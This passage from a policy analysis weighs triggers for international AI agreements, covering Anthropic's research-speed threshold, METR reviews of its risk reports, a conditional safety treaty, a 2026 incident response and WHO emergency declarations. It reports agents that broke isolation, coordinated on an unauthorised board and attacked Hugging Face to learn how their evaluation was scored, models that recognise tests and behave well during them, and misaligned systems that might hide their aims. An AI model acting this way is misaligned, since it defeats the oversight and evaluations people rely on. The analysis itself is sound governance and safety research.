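Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes about a tenfold speed-up in researchers' labour, so the two readings differ greatly. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities.

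Under the July wording, AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year, but would now improve by only 5 without AI's help because researchers have used up the easy ideas. If AI keeps the rate at 10, it has doubled the pace of progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it reasons that such a trend would probably not accelerate. That choice is defensible, but it took effect on 8 July, and METR later judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold as of a week after that date.

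States would need to make such corrections too, because the threshold has, in Anthropic's words, "proven difficult to operationalize". They could keep the old wording in force for six months after any change, so that nobody could redefine a threshold just before crossing it.

### Whether outsiders can confirm a finding

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, need to approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. Outside review is compulsory when a public report omits important evidence and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded meets its AI-research threshold. Unless the trust asks for a review, the requirement therefore depends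 on the company's own judgment of its model.

An outside review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

An October review gives a better idea of how much outsiders can confirm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its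 methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. A treaty would need stronger evidence to conclude that risk is low. Evidence that one model has limited capability doesn't carry over to the next, so evaluators would have to establish it again for each new model.

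In an eleven-week assessment, greater access led METR to cast doubt on Anthropic's finding that it had not crossed the AI-research threshold. METR (2026) had less access when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, and that test left the question open. METR had ten business days and did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could also review and edit the published summary.

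Part of the difficulty is that companies rarely make claims an auditor could check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they publish no standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

### When models recognise the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. In November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs that its model recognised tests in the system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

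Dangerous models that recognise a test and behave well during it mainly make reassuring results less reliable. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a test detects 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. If the test finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to 5 percent. But suppose half of the dangerous models the test would have caught recognise it and behave well. The test then detects only 40 percent of dangerous models, and a clean result leaves the chance of danger at about 14 percent. A government that still relied on the 5 percent figure would underestimate the danger by almost a factor of three.

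Examiners with access to the weights can reduce the problem by studying the model's inner workings and training it to use its full ability on a task. A public authority can demand that access more easily than a contractor can negotiate it.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) extend the if-then idea to states in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Under their conditional AI safety treaty, members would pause a model's development if public experts found its risk unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover civilian and military projects, and they think it could be effective only if the United States and China joined.

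The process starts with a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Models that exceed it would need audits, while the rest would face no special oversight. Because the limit only selects models for examination, setting it too low would cause extra work rather than needless pauses. Earlier proposals put such limits anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold range. Scholefield and colleagues name no figure and would let AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set and revise the limit.

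Public institutes would audit the model at intervals during development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security against theft and its risk management, including whether its staff prioritize safety. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member state would have to make sure development stopped. No political body would vote on the finding, so in principle the trigger would be close to automatic.

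| Fault in company commitments | What the treaty changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Vague thresholds | A computing limit selects the models to examine | No definition of an unacceptable risk |
| Developers judge their own case | Public institutes judge it | Institutes may get full access only to models from their own country |
| Companies rewrite promises as rivals advance | The same rules bind every developer in the member states | Governments compete too, and their institutes can change the limit |
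| Models recognise tests | Examiners see inside the model and also audit the developer | No test can yet certify that a model is safe |

The missing definition could cause the most trouble. Scholefield and colleagues write that institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but also that states should pause development if institutes determine that it does. The models of 2025 would have met neither condition, because their developers could not show that the models were safe or that they were dangerous. If doubt were enough for a pause, development might have stopped that year. If the institutes first had to determine that a model posed an unacceptable risk, developers could have continued for as long as the evidence stayed ambiguous.

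National institutes could also recreate the problem of self-judgment at the level of states, with an American institute judging American companies and a Chinese one judging Chinese companies. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations together performed similar functions. They suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but member states would still be responsible for enforcing a pause.

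The treaty does not exempt an international research institute. A joint project would face the same audits as everyone else, and the same finding could stop it. This answers the objection to MAGIC that a consortium should not be free to do what it forbids others to do.

Some other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review do use thresholds to move work into a joint laboratory. Under a plan by Cass-Beggs and others, only an international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control methods existed. This is an if-then commitment with pooling as the response, applied to one model at a time. But the levels are qualitative, so states could disagree about when a model had reached one. They would also have to build the laboratory before any model did.

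The Existential Risk Observatory designed its conditional treaty specifically to guard against loss of control. The treaty does not address the geopolitical risks of a superintelligence that does what its owner intends. A country could therefore pass every audit with a system it can control and still use that system to dominate other countries.

Scholefield and colleagues accept that the public and policymakers may have to see the risk differently before any such treaty is possible. They warn that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, so they want companies to be required to report incidents.

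## Serious incidents as grounds for action

Under a capability threshold, governments would have to act before anyone has been hurt, and many people expect them to refuse until a shock forces them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, sets out that view. It was published in March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the second half of 2026 offers a rough test of that view.

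### Why a crisis might break the deadlock

Wilkinson and colleagues think that countries' current interests make a binding agreement close to impossible. The United States can regulate its AI companies domestically, so a treaty offers it little. China cannot accept inspections that would expose its model weights and training methods to outsiders. Most other countries want access to AI and investment more than they want strict rules. Regulators also lack the means to check what companies tell them. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which is less than major laboratories spend in a week.

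A crisis could change this because it makes inaction more damaging and leaves less time for objections. It can also concentrate authority in a few officials or experts, who can then bypass the people who would normally block a decision. Only rare and highly visible shocks have this effect, and the effect fades as attention shifts.

Their main example of a crisis that led to successful reform is the financial crisis of 2007–08. All the major economies had failing banks at the same time, economists understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Governments went on to create the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial oversight, and the Basel III rules on bank capital. They also created a working automatic trigger by scoring banks on their importance to the financial system. A bank that scores above a threshold faces closer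 supervision and must hold more capital.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 led to less change. This ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and caused about $8 billion in damage. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready. COVID-19 did far more harm than either and produced almost no lasting international arrangements. Wilkinson et al. attribute this to weak institutions, distrust of experts and arguments about who was to blame.

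They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce durable rules if nobody can deny the problem and it hurts all the major powers equally. It also helps if institutions already exist to coordinate the response and people trust the relevant experts.

Three crises are too few to show how often this works. One of their own examples, the 2016 Kigali Amendment, suggests that a shock isn't always necessary. Governments agreed to phase down a family of powerful greenhouse gases without first suffering a disaster. American officials had drafted the text years earlier, and it was ready when the politics changed.

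Serious incidents can lead governments to act without pooling control. After the 2008 financial crisis they tightened the rules for banks but left them competing, and after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 they agreed to warn one another about nuclear accidents but went on running their own reactors. A better precedent for pooling is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and West German coal and steel under a common authority a few years after the Second World War. But that took a war that killed tens of millions of people, and even the use of the atomic bomb at the end of that war did not persuade the great powers to pool nuclear development.

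### Preparing before the crisis

Crises mostly speed up mechanisms that already exist, so Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to build them now. Their main proposal is an "off-the-shelf" treaty. States would agree on its scope, main obligations and language in advance, and add modules they could match to the crisis when it came. The treaty would set red lines, which are risks its members have agreed are unacceptable, and crossing one would trigger a prepared response.

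They would also give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and give each government court-supervised emergency powers that take effect under predefined trigger conditions. Developers would build in ways to shut their systems down quickly. Governments would set up back-channels like the Moscow–Washington hotline, which followed the Cuban missile crisis, and investigate incidents jointly so they could agree on what had happened.

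Wilkinson and her co-authors leave governments to set the trigger conditions and don't propose a joint project. They think a formal international organisation for AI crises may be feasible one day, but for now they would rather expand the existing network of safety institutes. They call the approach second-best because they would prefer states to agree without a crisis.

Their method would be harder to apply to pooling. They suggest that drafters postpone questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until the treaty is about to take effect. That may work for a treaty on sharing information about accidents. But most of the negotiation over a pooling treaty would be about those questions, because states would have to know who controls and pays for the project before handing over their chips and model weights. A draft that left them unresolved would save little time in an emergency.

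### Evidence and opportunity

An incident can be evidence that changes what informed people should believe about the danger, and a political opening that changes what leaders are able to do. Some incidents have much more of one effect than the other. Security experts learned little from the WannaCry attack, since Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw two months earlier, but it let British officials reorganise the country's cyber defences. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before gave informed people a great deal of new evidence, but it has not yet led to any agreement between states.

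The value of an incident as evidence depends on how much more likely it was if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose people disagree about whether leading models in general tend to attack outside systems when they work in large groups. If the models do, the chance of seeing such an attack in a given year might be 60 percent. If they don't, the chance might be 15 percent, because one company's mistake could still cause an attack. After an attack, someone who had put the probability of a general tendency at 20 percent should raise it to 50 percent, and someone who had put it at 80 percent should raise it to 94 percent.

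If an engineer found an equally unlikely near miss in a company's logs, it would justify the same change of mind, though few politicians would hear about it. A trigger should therefore depend on what investigators learn from an incident, not on how much publicity it gets. Politicians will be tempted to go by publicity instead, because it gives them the opportunity to act.

### The Hugging Face incident

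In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. In its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

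Amodei describes the agents as a fanatically devoted collective, some of which sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He thinks the incident shouldn't be dismissed as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic. That matters for the estimate above, since incidents at several companies are much harder to explain as one company's mistake. His claim about Anthropic is more credible than his claim about its rivals, because the admission embarrasses him.

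The incident was therefore good evidence of danger, but much weaker evidence that competition was the cause. The case for pooling, unlike the case for better safeguards, depends on that premise. METR investigated how the agents behaved and reasoned. To support pooling, investigators would also have had to find that OpenAI had isolated its agents carelessly because a rival was close behind.

### What followed

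| Date (2026) | Event | What the participants committed to |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 September | Employees of AI companies sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing, but they ask for international tools to manage the speed of development |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his three-step plan | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators |
| 25–26 September | The United States and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel | Further talks by November, and a way to alert each other |
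| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military decisions that use AI |

More than 1,200 employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and Amodei borrowed its name for his own plan to slow AI development.

The first of Amodei's three steps is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic promised to do this alone and asked governments to require it of the others. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government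 support. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance. The steps need not happen in that order. Amodei later added a proposal for legal speed limits.

Rival companies broadly agreed. OpenAI joined the call for limits, as Euronews reported, and other leaders spoke in favour of slowing down. The second step was legally difficult, as a lawsuit soon showed. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

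#### The dialogue with China

The two governments announced their dialogue after Xi's visit to Washington in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The Americans called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese called it the AI Dialogue. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

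On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month, or whether the two governments count the leaders' meeting as the promised exchange.

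The clearest result was about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but Bessent's account is narrower. A rule about military decisions would not have applied to the agents in July, because they were taking part in a company's test.

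The incident channel is more relevant, but two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. As a trigger, the channel has a rough indicator (a serious incident) but no public threshold or consequence.

#### The White House accord

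Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Amodei, who signed it, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

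### What the incident caused

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first is that AI progress had accelerated sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second is the break-in. He might have written much the same essay without it, though probably with less about misalignment.

The diplomacy had begun earlier. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, two months before the break-in. AI was already on the agenda alongside trade when officials from the two countries met in New York on 20 September, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly,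 Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for the incident line before the two presidents sat down.

Domestic politics played a large part in the accord. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, at a time when new data centres had provoked opposition in both parties and congressional elections were five weeks away.

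The break-in probably had most influence on the details of the agreements. A channel for serious incidents is easier to justify just after one has happened, and Amodei wants his embedded evaluators to report incidents as well as check commitments. The timing of the agreements fits the calendar of summits and elections better than the date of the break-in.

### Why the result was talks and audits

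Wilkinson and colleagues' conditions would have predicted a limited response. The incident took place in a field with trusted experts, and METR established the main facts within weeks. But the harm was small and fell on one American platform, so it gave China no particular reason to make concessions. No existing institution could have coordinated a response by the United States and China.

The people with influence did not ask for pooling either. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. Beijing welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). No government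 had adopted MacAskill's draft treaty for a joint project.

The evidence did not justify pooling either. Better isolation, audits and embedded evaluators were more direct remedies for what went wrong in July than pooling would have been.

It may also be too early to judge. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and the two countries agreed on the incident channel, a similar measure, faster. Deeper reforms take longer. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Financial Stability Board followed in April 2009, and regulators published the Basel III rules in December 2010, 27 months after the failure. A reform that took as long from July 2026 would arrive in October 2028. In their November forecasts, Lifland and his co-authors expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then, by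 mid-2028 at the latest.

### Turning point or strategy

Optimists can point to how far positions moved in a few months. The head of a leading company argued for slowing down, its competitors broadly agreed, and two rival governments promised to warn each other about accidents. Anthropic has let outsiders work inside the company, which is unusual in a secretive industry. If the accord becomes law and the warning channel gets staff and rules, people may later see the summer of 2026 as when AI governance became serious.

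A more cynical reading is that the companies were protecting their position. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A common speed limit would protect the leading company from being overtaken, and a legal duty to admit evaluators would place a burden on Anthropic's rivals that Anthropic already bears. Amodei acknowledges that critics have long accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

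Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by at least six weeks counts against the purely cynical view, because the delay puts the company at a disadvantage while its competitors are free to continue. But a six-week delay is only a modest disadvantage. A better test would be whether a leading company still supported a limit that let its rivals catch up.

Others may conclude that companies should not set the pace of AI development. The break-in happened during one company's test of its own agents, and the accord still relies on companies to police themselves. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants governments to require embedded evaluators and thinks society must have a say in how people use AI. This is a strong argument for public authority over AI developers, but a national regulator could provide that authority. The argument therefore supports pooling only if national regulators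 fail because their governments are racing too.

### Why incidents make poor triggers

A serious incident may come too late to serve as the trigger. If Amodei is right, a swarm able to take over the internet could appear between March and September 2027. If states had treated the July 2026 break-in as a trigger and needed 18 months to merge their projects, they would have finished in January 2028, after that period had ended.

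Damage is also a bad guide to how close a disaster is. When choosing his tripwires, Karnofsky looked for dangers that could plausibly cost more than $10 billion. A treaty that counted only incidents of that size would have excluded both WannaCry and the Hugging Face break-in. The internet takeover that Amodei fears could cost hundreds of billions, so the first incident to count under such a treaty might be far above the threshold.

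There may be no warning incident, because a misaligned system might hide its aims, or a country could use obedient, reliable AI to dominate its neighbours. Developers could also make incidents rarer without making AI safer, for instance by training models to avoid the specific behaviour behind the last incident, so a year without incidents would be weak evidence of progress.

When incidents happen, the people who know about them may keep quiet. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the information about AI failures. A company that expected to lose its independence after a serious incident would have a strong reason to call it a routine malfunction, and a secret military project would have a stronger one. Where competition discourages openness, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest anonymous or aggregated reports as a stopgap. These would help researchers spot patterns,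 but no state would merge its laboratories because of a report that hid whose system had failed. A treaty could punish concealment more severely than the incident itself and give embedded evaluators the right to report directly to an international body.

Even a public incident may lead only to a search for someone to blame. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the July attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state may well be right, but if everyone regards the attack as one company's negligence, the natural remedy is damages, and other developers can carry on as before. Blame does more harm between countries, because a government that accepts a shared cause may also have to accept some of the responsibility. During the pandemic, quarrels over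 the origin of the virus made cooperation harder.

Someone could also stage an incident. Campaigners who want pooling, or a government that wants to halt a rival's programme, might provoke agents into attacking something, or remove a safeguard and wait for something to go wrong. More subtly, they could publish the most alarming logs and withhold the rest. Investigators could guard against this by obtaining the complete logs and trying to reproduce the behaviour on a copy of the model that they control. They would need access agreed beforehand, because a company under suspicion has an incentive to delay.

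Finally, a serious incident may frighten a government into speeding up AI development instead of pooling it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. By that reasoning, a serious AI attack from China would be a reason for the United States to build faster. The two governments would be more likely to avoid this reaction if they agreed on the first steps after an incident, such as a joint investigation, before either knew whose system would cause it.

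## Emergency declarations in public health

Governments have already agreed on first steps of this kind for disease outbreaks, which also grow fast and which the affected country may also prefer to hide. The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern. It has done so nine times since 2009, which makes the declaration the best-documented discretionary trigger for a fast-growing danger.

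### How a declaration works

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every state, health officials who learn of an outbreak ask four questions. Is its effect on health serious? Is it unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it? If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. WHO can also follow up reports from doctors or newspapers and ask the government to confirm them.

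The test for a declaration is stricter. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. WHO's Director-General consults the affected government and a committee of outside experts. The amended Regulations, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), give the Director-General and the government 48 hours to agree on whether there is an emergency. If they don't agree, the matter still goes to the committee. The committee advises, but the Director-General makes the final decision.

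After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless WHO renews them. States don't have to follow them. A state that goes further, for instance by closing its border, may have to give WHO its scientific reasons, but WHO cannot punish it. The declaration does not oblige anyone to provide money. States' main legal duties, to detect and report outbreaks, apply whether or not there is an emergency. The Director-General ends the emergency when the event no longer meets the definition.

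This trigger has several features that OpenAI's promise to assist a rival lacked, including a named decision-maker and an exit. Its weakest part is what happens once it is triggered.

### Five declarations

| Outbreak | Declared | What WHO knew at the time | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | About two dozen confirmed cases in Mexico and the United States, and some 60 deaths in Mexico that might be connected | Excessive |
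| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 1,711 cases and 932 deaths in four countries | Months late |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries | At least a week late, and widely ignored |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | More than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, and five deaths | Little help for the worst-affected country |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | 10 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths | None of this kind, but the outbreak kept growing |

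Most criticism of the H1N1 response concerned a second decision, in June 2009, when WHO moved to the top of a separate six-phase scale and declared a pandemic. Some European governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect on that declaration, so for them it was close to an automatic trigger. The scale measured how far the virus had spread, not how ill it made people, and most cases turned out to be mild. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about six million people. WHO had also kept the names of its advisers secret, which fed suspicions that the drug industry had influenced them. In 2011 a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of such influence but criticised WHO for having no consistent measure of severity.

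WHO made the opposite error with Ebola by declaring an emergency too late. It announced the outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014 and waited 138 days to declare an emergency, although the aid group Médecins Sans Frontières had said in June that the disease was out of control. Emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected governments and damaging their economies. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking called the delay unjustifiable. The epidemic killed more than 11,300 people.

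The same worries affected decisions about a later Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Between October 2018 and June 2019 the committee met three times and advised against declaring an emergency each time, partly because it expected a declaration to bring travel restrictions and little benefit. WHO declared one in July 2019, after more than 1,600 people had died. Under the Regulations, the decision depends on whether an event is extraordinary and likely to spread, and the usefulness of a declaration is not a criterion. Mullen and colleagues, who studied the committees' public statements in 2020, found that the committees had applied the legal criteria inconsistently.

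The committee split over COVID-19 when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. There were 557 confirmed cases, and several members thought it too early for a declaration because of its "restrictive and binary nature". A week later, the number of confirmed cases in China was about fourteen times as high, partly because of better testing, and the committee agreed that there was an emergency. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. But it was more critical of the many governments that waited through February to see how things developed. A declaration on 22 January would have given those governments eight more days, but they might not have used them.

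In 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, overruled his advisers for the first time. Nine members of the mpox committee opposed a declaration and six supported one, and he declared an emergency two days after they met. Rich countries then vaccinated their own people. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports the Independent Panel's finding that no vaccines were available in Congo, the centre of the disease. By 2023 there were signs of rising case numbers and a new variant in Congo, but WHO did not declare a second emergency until August 2024.

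#### The fast declaration of 2026

The most recent case comes closest to testing whether acting quickly is enough. On 5 May 2026 WHO learned of suspected Ebola cases in Ituri, a province in eastern Congo. The first samples tested negative, but the national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the disease on 14 May (WHO, 2026). Tedros declared an emergency three days later, the first time a Director-General had done so before convening the committee. The committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with him.

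The evidence was still limited. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) addresses each of the three criteria. The event was extraordinary partly because eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than detected, and because no approved vaccine or treatment exists for this type of Ebola. It had already spread abroad, because two travellers from Congo had fallen ill in Kampala, Uganda. Establishing its true extent required international help. Tedros treated uncertainty about the number of cases as a reason to act, whereas several committee members had wanted to wait in January 2020 because of such uncertainty.

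By 30 November, Congo had recorded 12,254 cases and 6,025 deaths, according to Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026). It was already the second-largest Ebola epidemic ever. The outbreak might still have been worse without the early declaration, and the conditions were very difficult. Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning amid rising infections* (2026) reported that WHO had verified 81 attacks on healthcare by mid-November. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) describes insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Of the 720 people who died in the three weeks before the report, 452 died outside treatment centres. An earlier declaration could not have removed those obstacles, and the virus had circulated for some time before anyone detected it.

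### When reporting brings penalties

In its statement of 17 May, WHO advised every country to keep its borders open, arguing that closures push travellers onto unmonitored routes and hamper the response. The next day the United States announced an entry ban on most visitors from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan (Scientific American, 2026). Jordan and Bahrain followed on 19 May and Canada on 27 May (Reuters, *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*, 2026). The European Union declined to join them. KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, near Kampala, because crews that had been there could no longer enter some other countries.

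Uganda had reported its cases openly. Tedros said in June that the restrictions did little against the disease and harmed the country's economy, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026). He had already warned that such measures could discourage honest reporting, as Anadolu Agency's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026) reported. That has not happened so far in this outbreak, as the Congolese government has continued to publish its figures. But other governments can learn from a pattern of such restrictions. Nearly a quarter of WHO's members restricted travel or trade beyond its advice during the 2014 epidemic. In November 2021 many countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days of South Africa's announcement of the Omicron variant of COVID-19.

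How strongly this discourages reporting depends on how likely others are to find out anyway. Suppose reporting an outbreak costs a country L in lost travel and trade. If the country hides the outbreak, others discover it with probability q, and the country then loses L plus a penalty P for concealment. A government that cares only about these losses will report if L is less than q × (L + P), so the penalty must exceed L × (1 − q) / q. That is a ninth of L if discovery is 90 percent likely, and four times L if it is 20 percent likely.

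The Regulations impose no penalty for concealment, but aid for countries that report could also deter it. The aid would have to be worth more than (1 − q) × L, which is 10 percent of the loss from reporting if the chance of discovery is 90 percent, and 80 percent of the loss if the chance is 20 percent. Outbreaks are usually closer to the first case, because infected people travel and foreign laboratories test them. An accident inside an AI company is closer to the second. An AI treaty would therefore need much larger penalties or rewards than a health treaty, or inspectors who make discovery more likely.

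A treaty could also make reporting less harmful to the party that reports. Under the Regulations, WHO generally does not share a state's notification with other states until it declares an emergency or certain other conditions are met. The planned incident channel between the United States and China could have a similar rule. Confidentiality is less useful if a report might lead to pooling, because everyone would notice a merger of the leading laboratories. Applying the merger equally to every developer would help, because the one that reported would not fall behind its rivals. The leading developer would still have the most to lose, though, and it is probably also the most likely to see the danger first.

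### A yes-or-no alarm

Until 2025 WHO had only one formal level of emergency under the Regulations, so a single decision had to cover sending investigators, warning hospitals and alerting airlines worldwide. These actions have very different costs, so under the earlier cost formula each should have its own threshold. A committee with only one level tends to choose a threshold that suits the most expensive response, which delays the cheaper measures too. In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, which Stocking's panel had recommended five years earlier.

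The 2024 amendments to the Regulations, in force since 19 September 2025, added a level at the top instead. A "pandemic emergency" is an emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

1. It has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
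4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

The words "at high risk" let the Director-General act before the damage occurs. Tedros first applied the new definition in May 2026, when he found that the Ebola outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. This let him raise the alarm without suggesting another COVID-19. But the new level does not address the problem of January 2020, when the committee hesitated to declare even an ordinary emergency. Negotiators discussed an "early action alert" below the emergency level but left it out of the final text.

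The 2024 amendments do not bind every country. Under the Regulations, an amendment applies to each state unless it rejects the amendment by a deadline. The United States rejected them in July 2025, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty, and left WHO in January 2026. Italy and Israel also announced rejections in July 2025. An opt-out rule brings in states that would never get round to ratifying a treaty. It would work less well for pooling, which might fail if the state with most of the chips opted out, even if no other state did.

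The lesson for AI is to decide on modest early measures separately from a merger. But adding levels does not fix bad indicators. The 2009 influenza scale had six phases, and its top phase still caused a false alarm because the phases tracked the wrong thing. Each additional level also gives governments another boundary to argue about, which would be a bigger problem for AI because experts still disagree about how to measure research speed.

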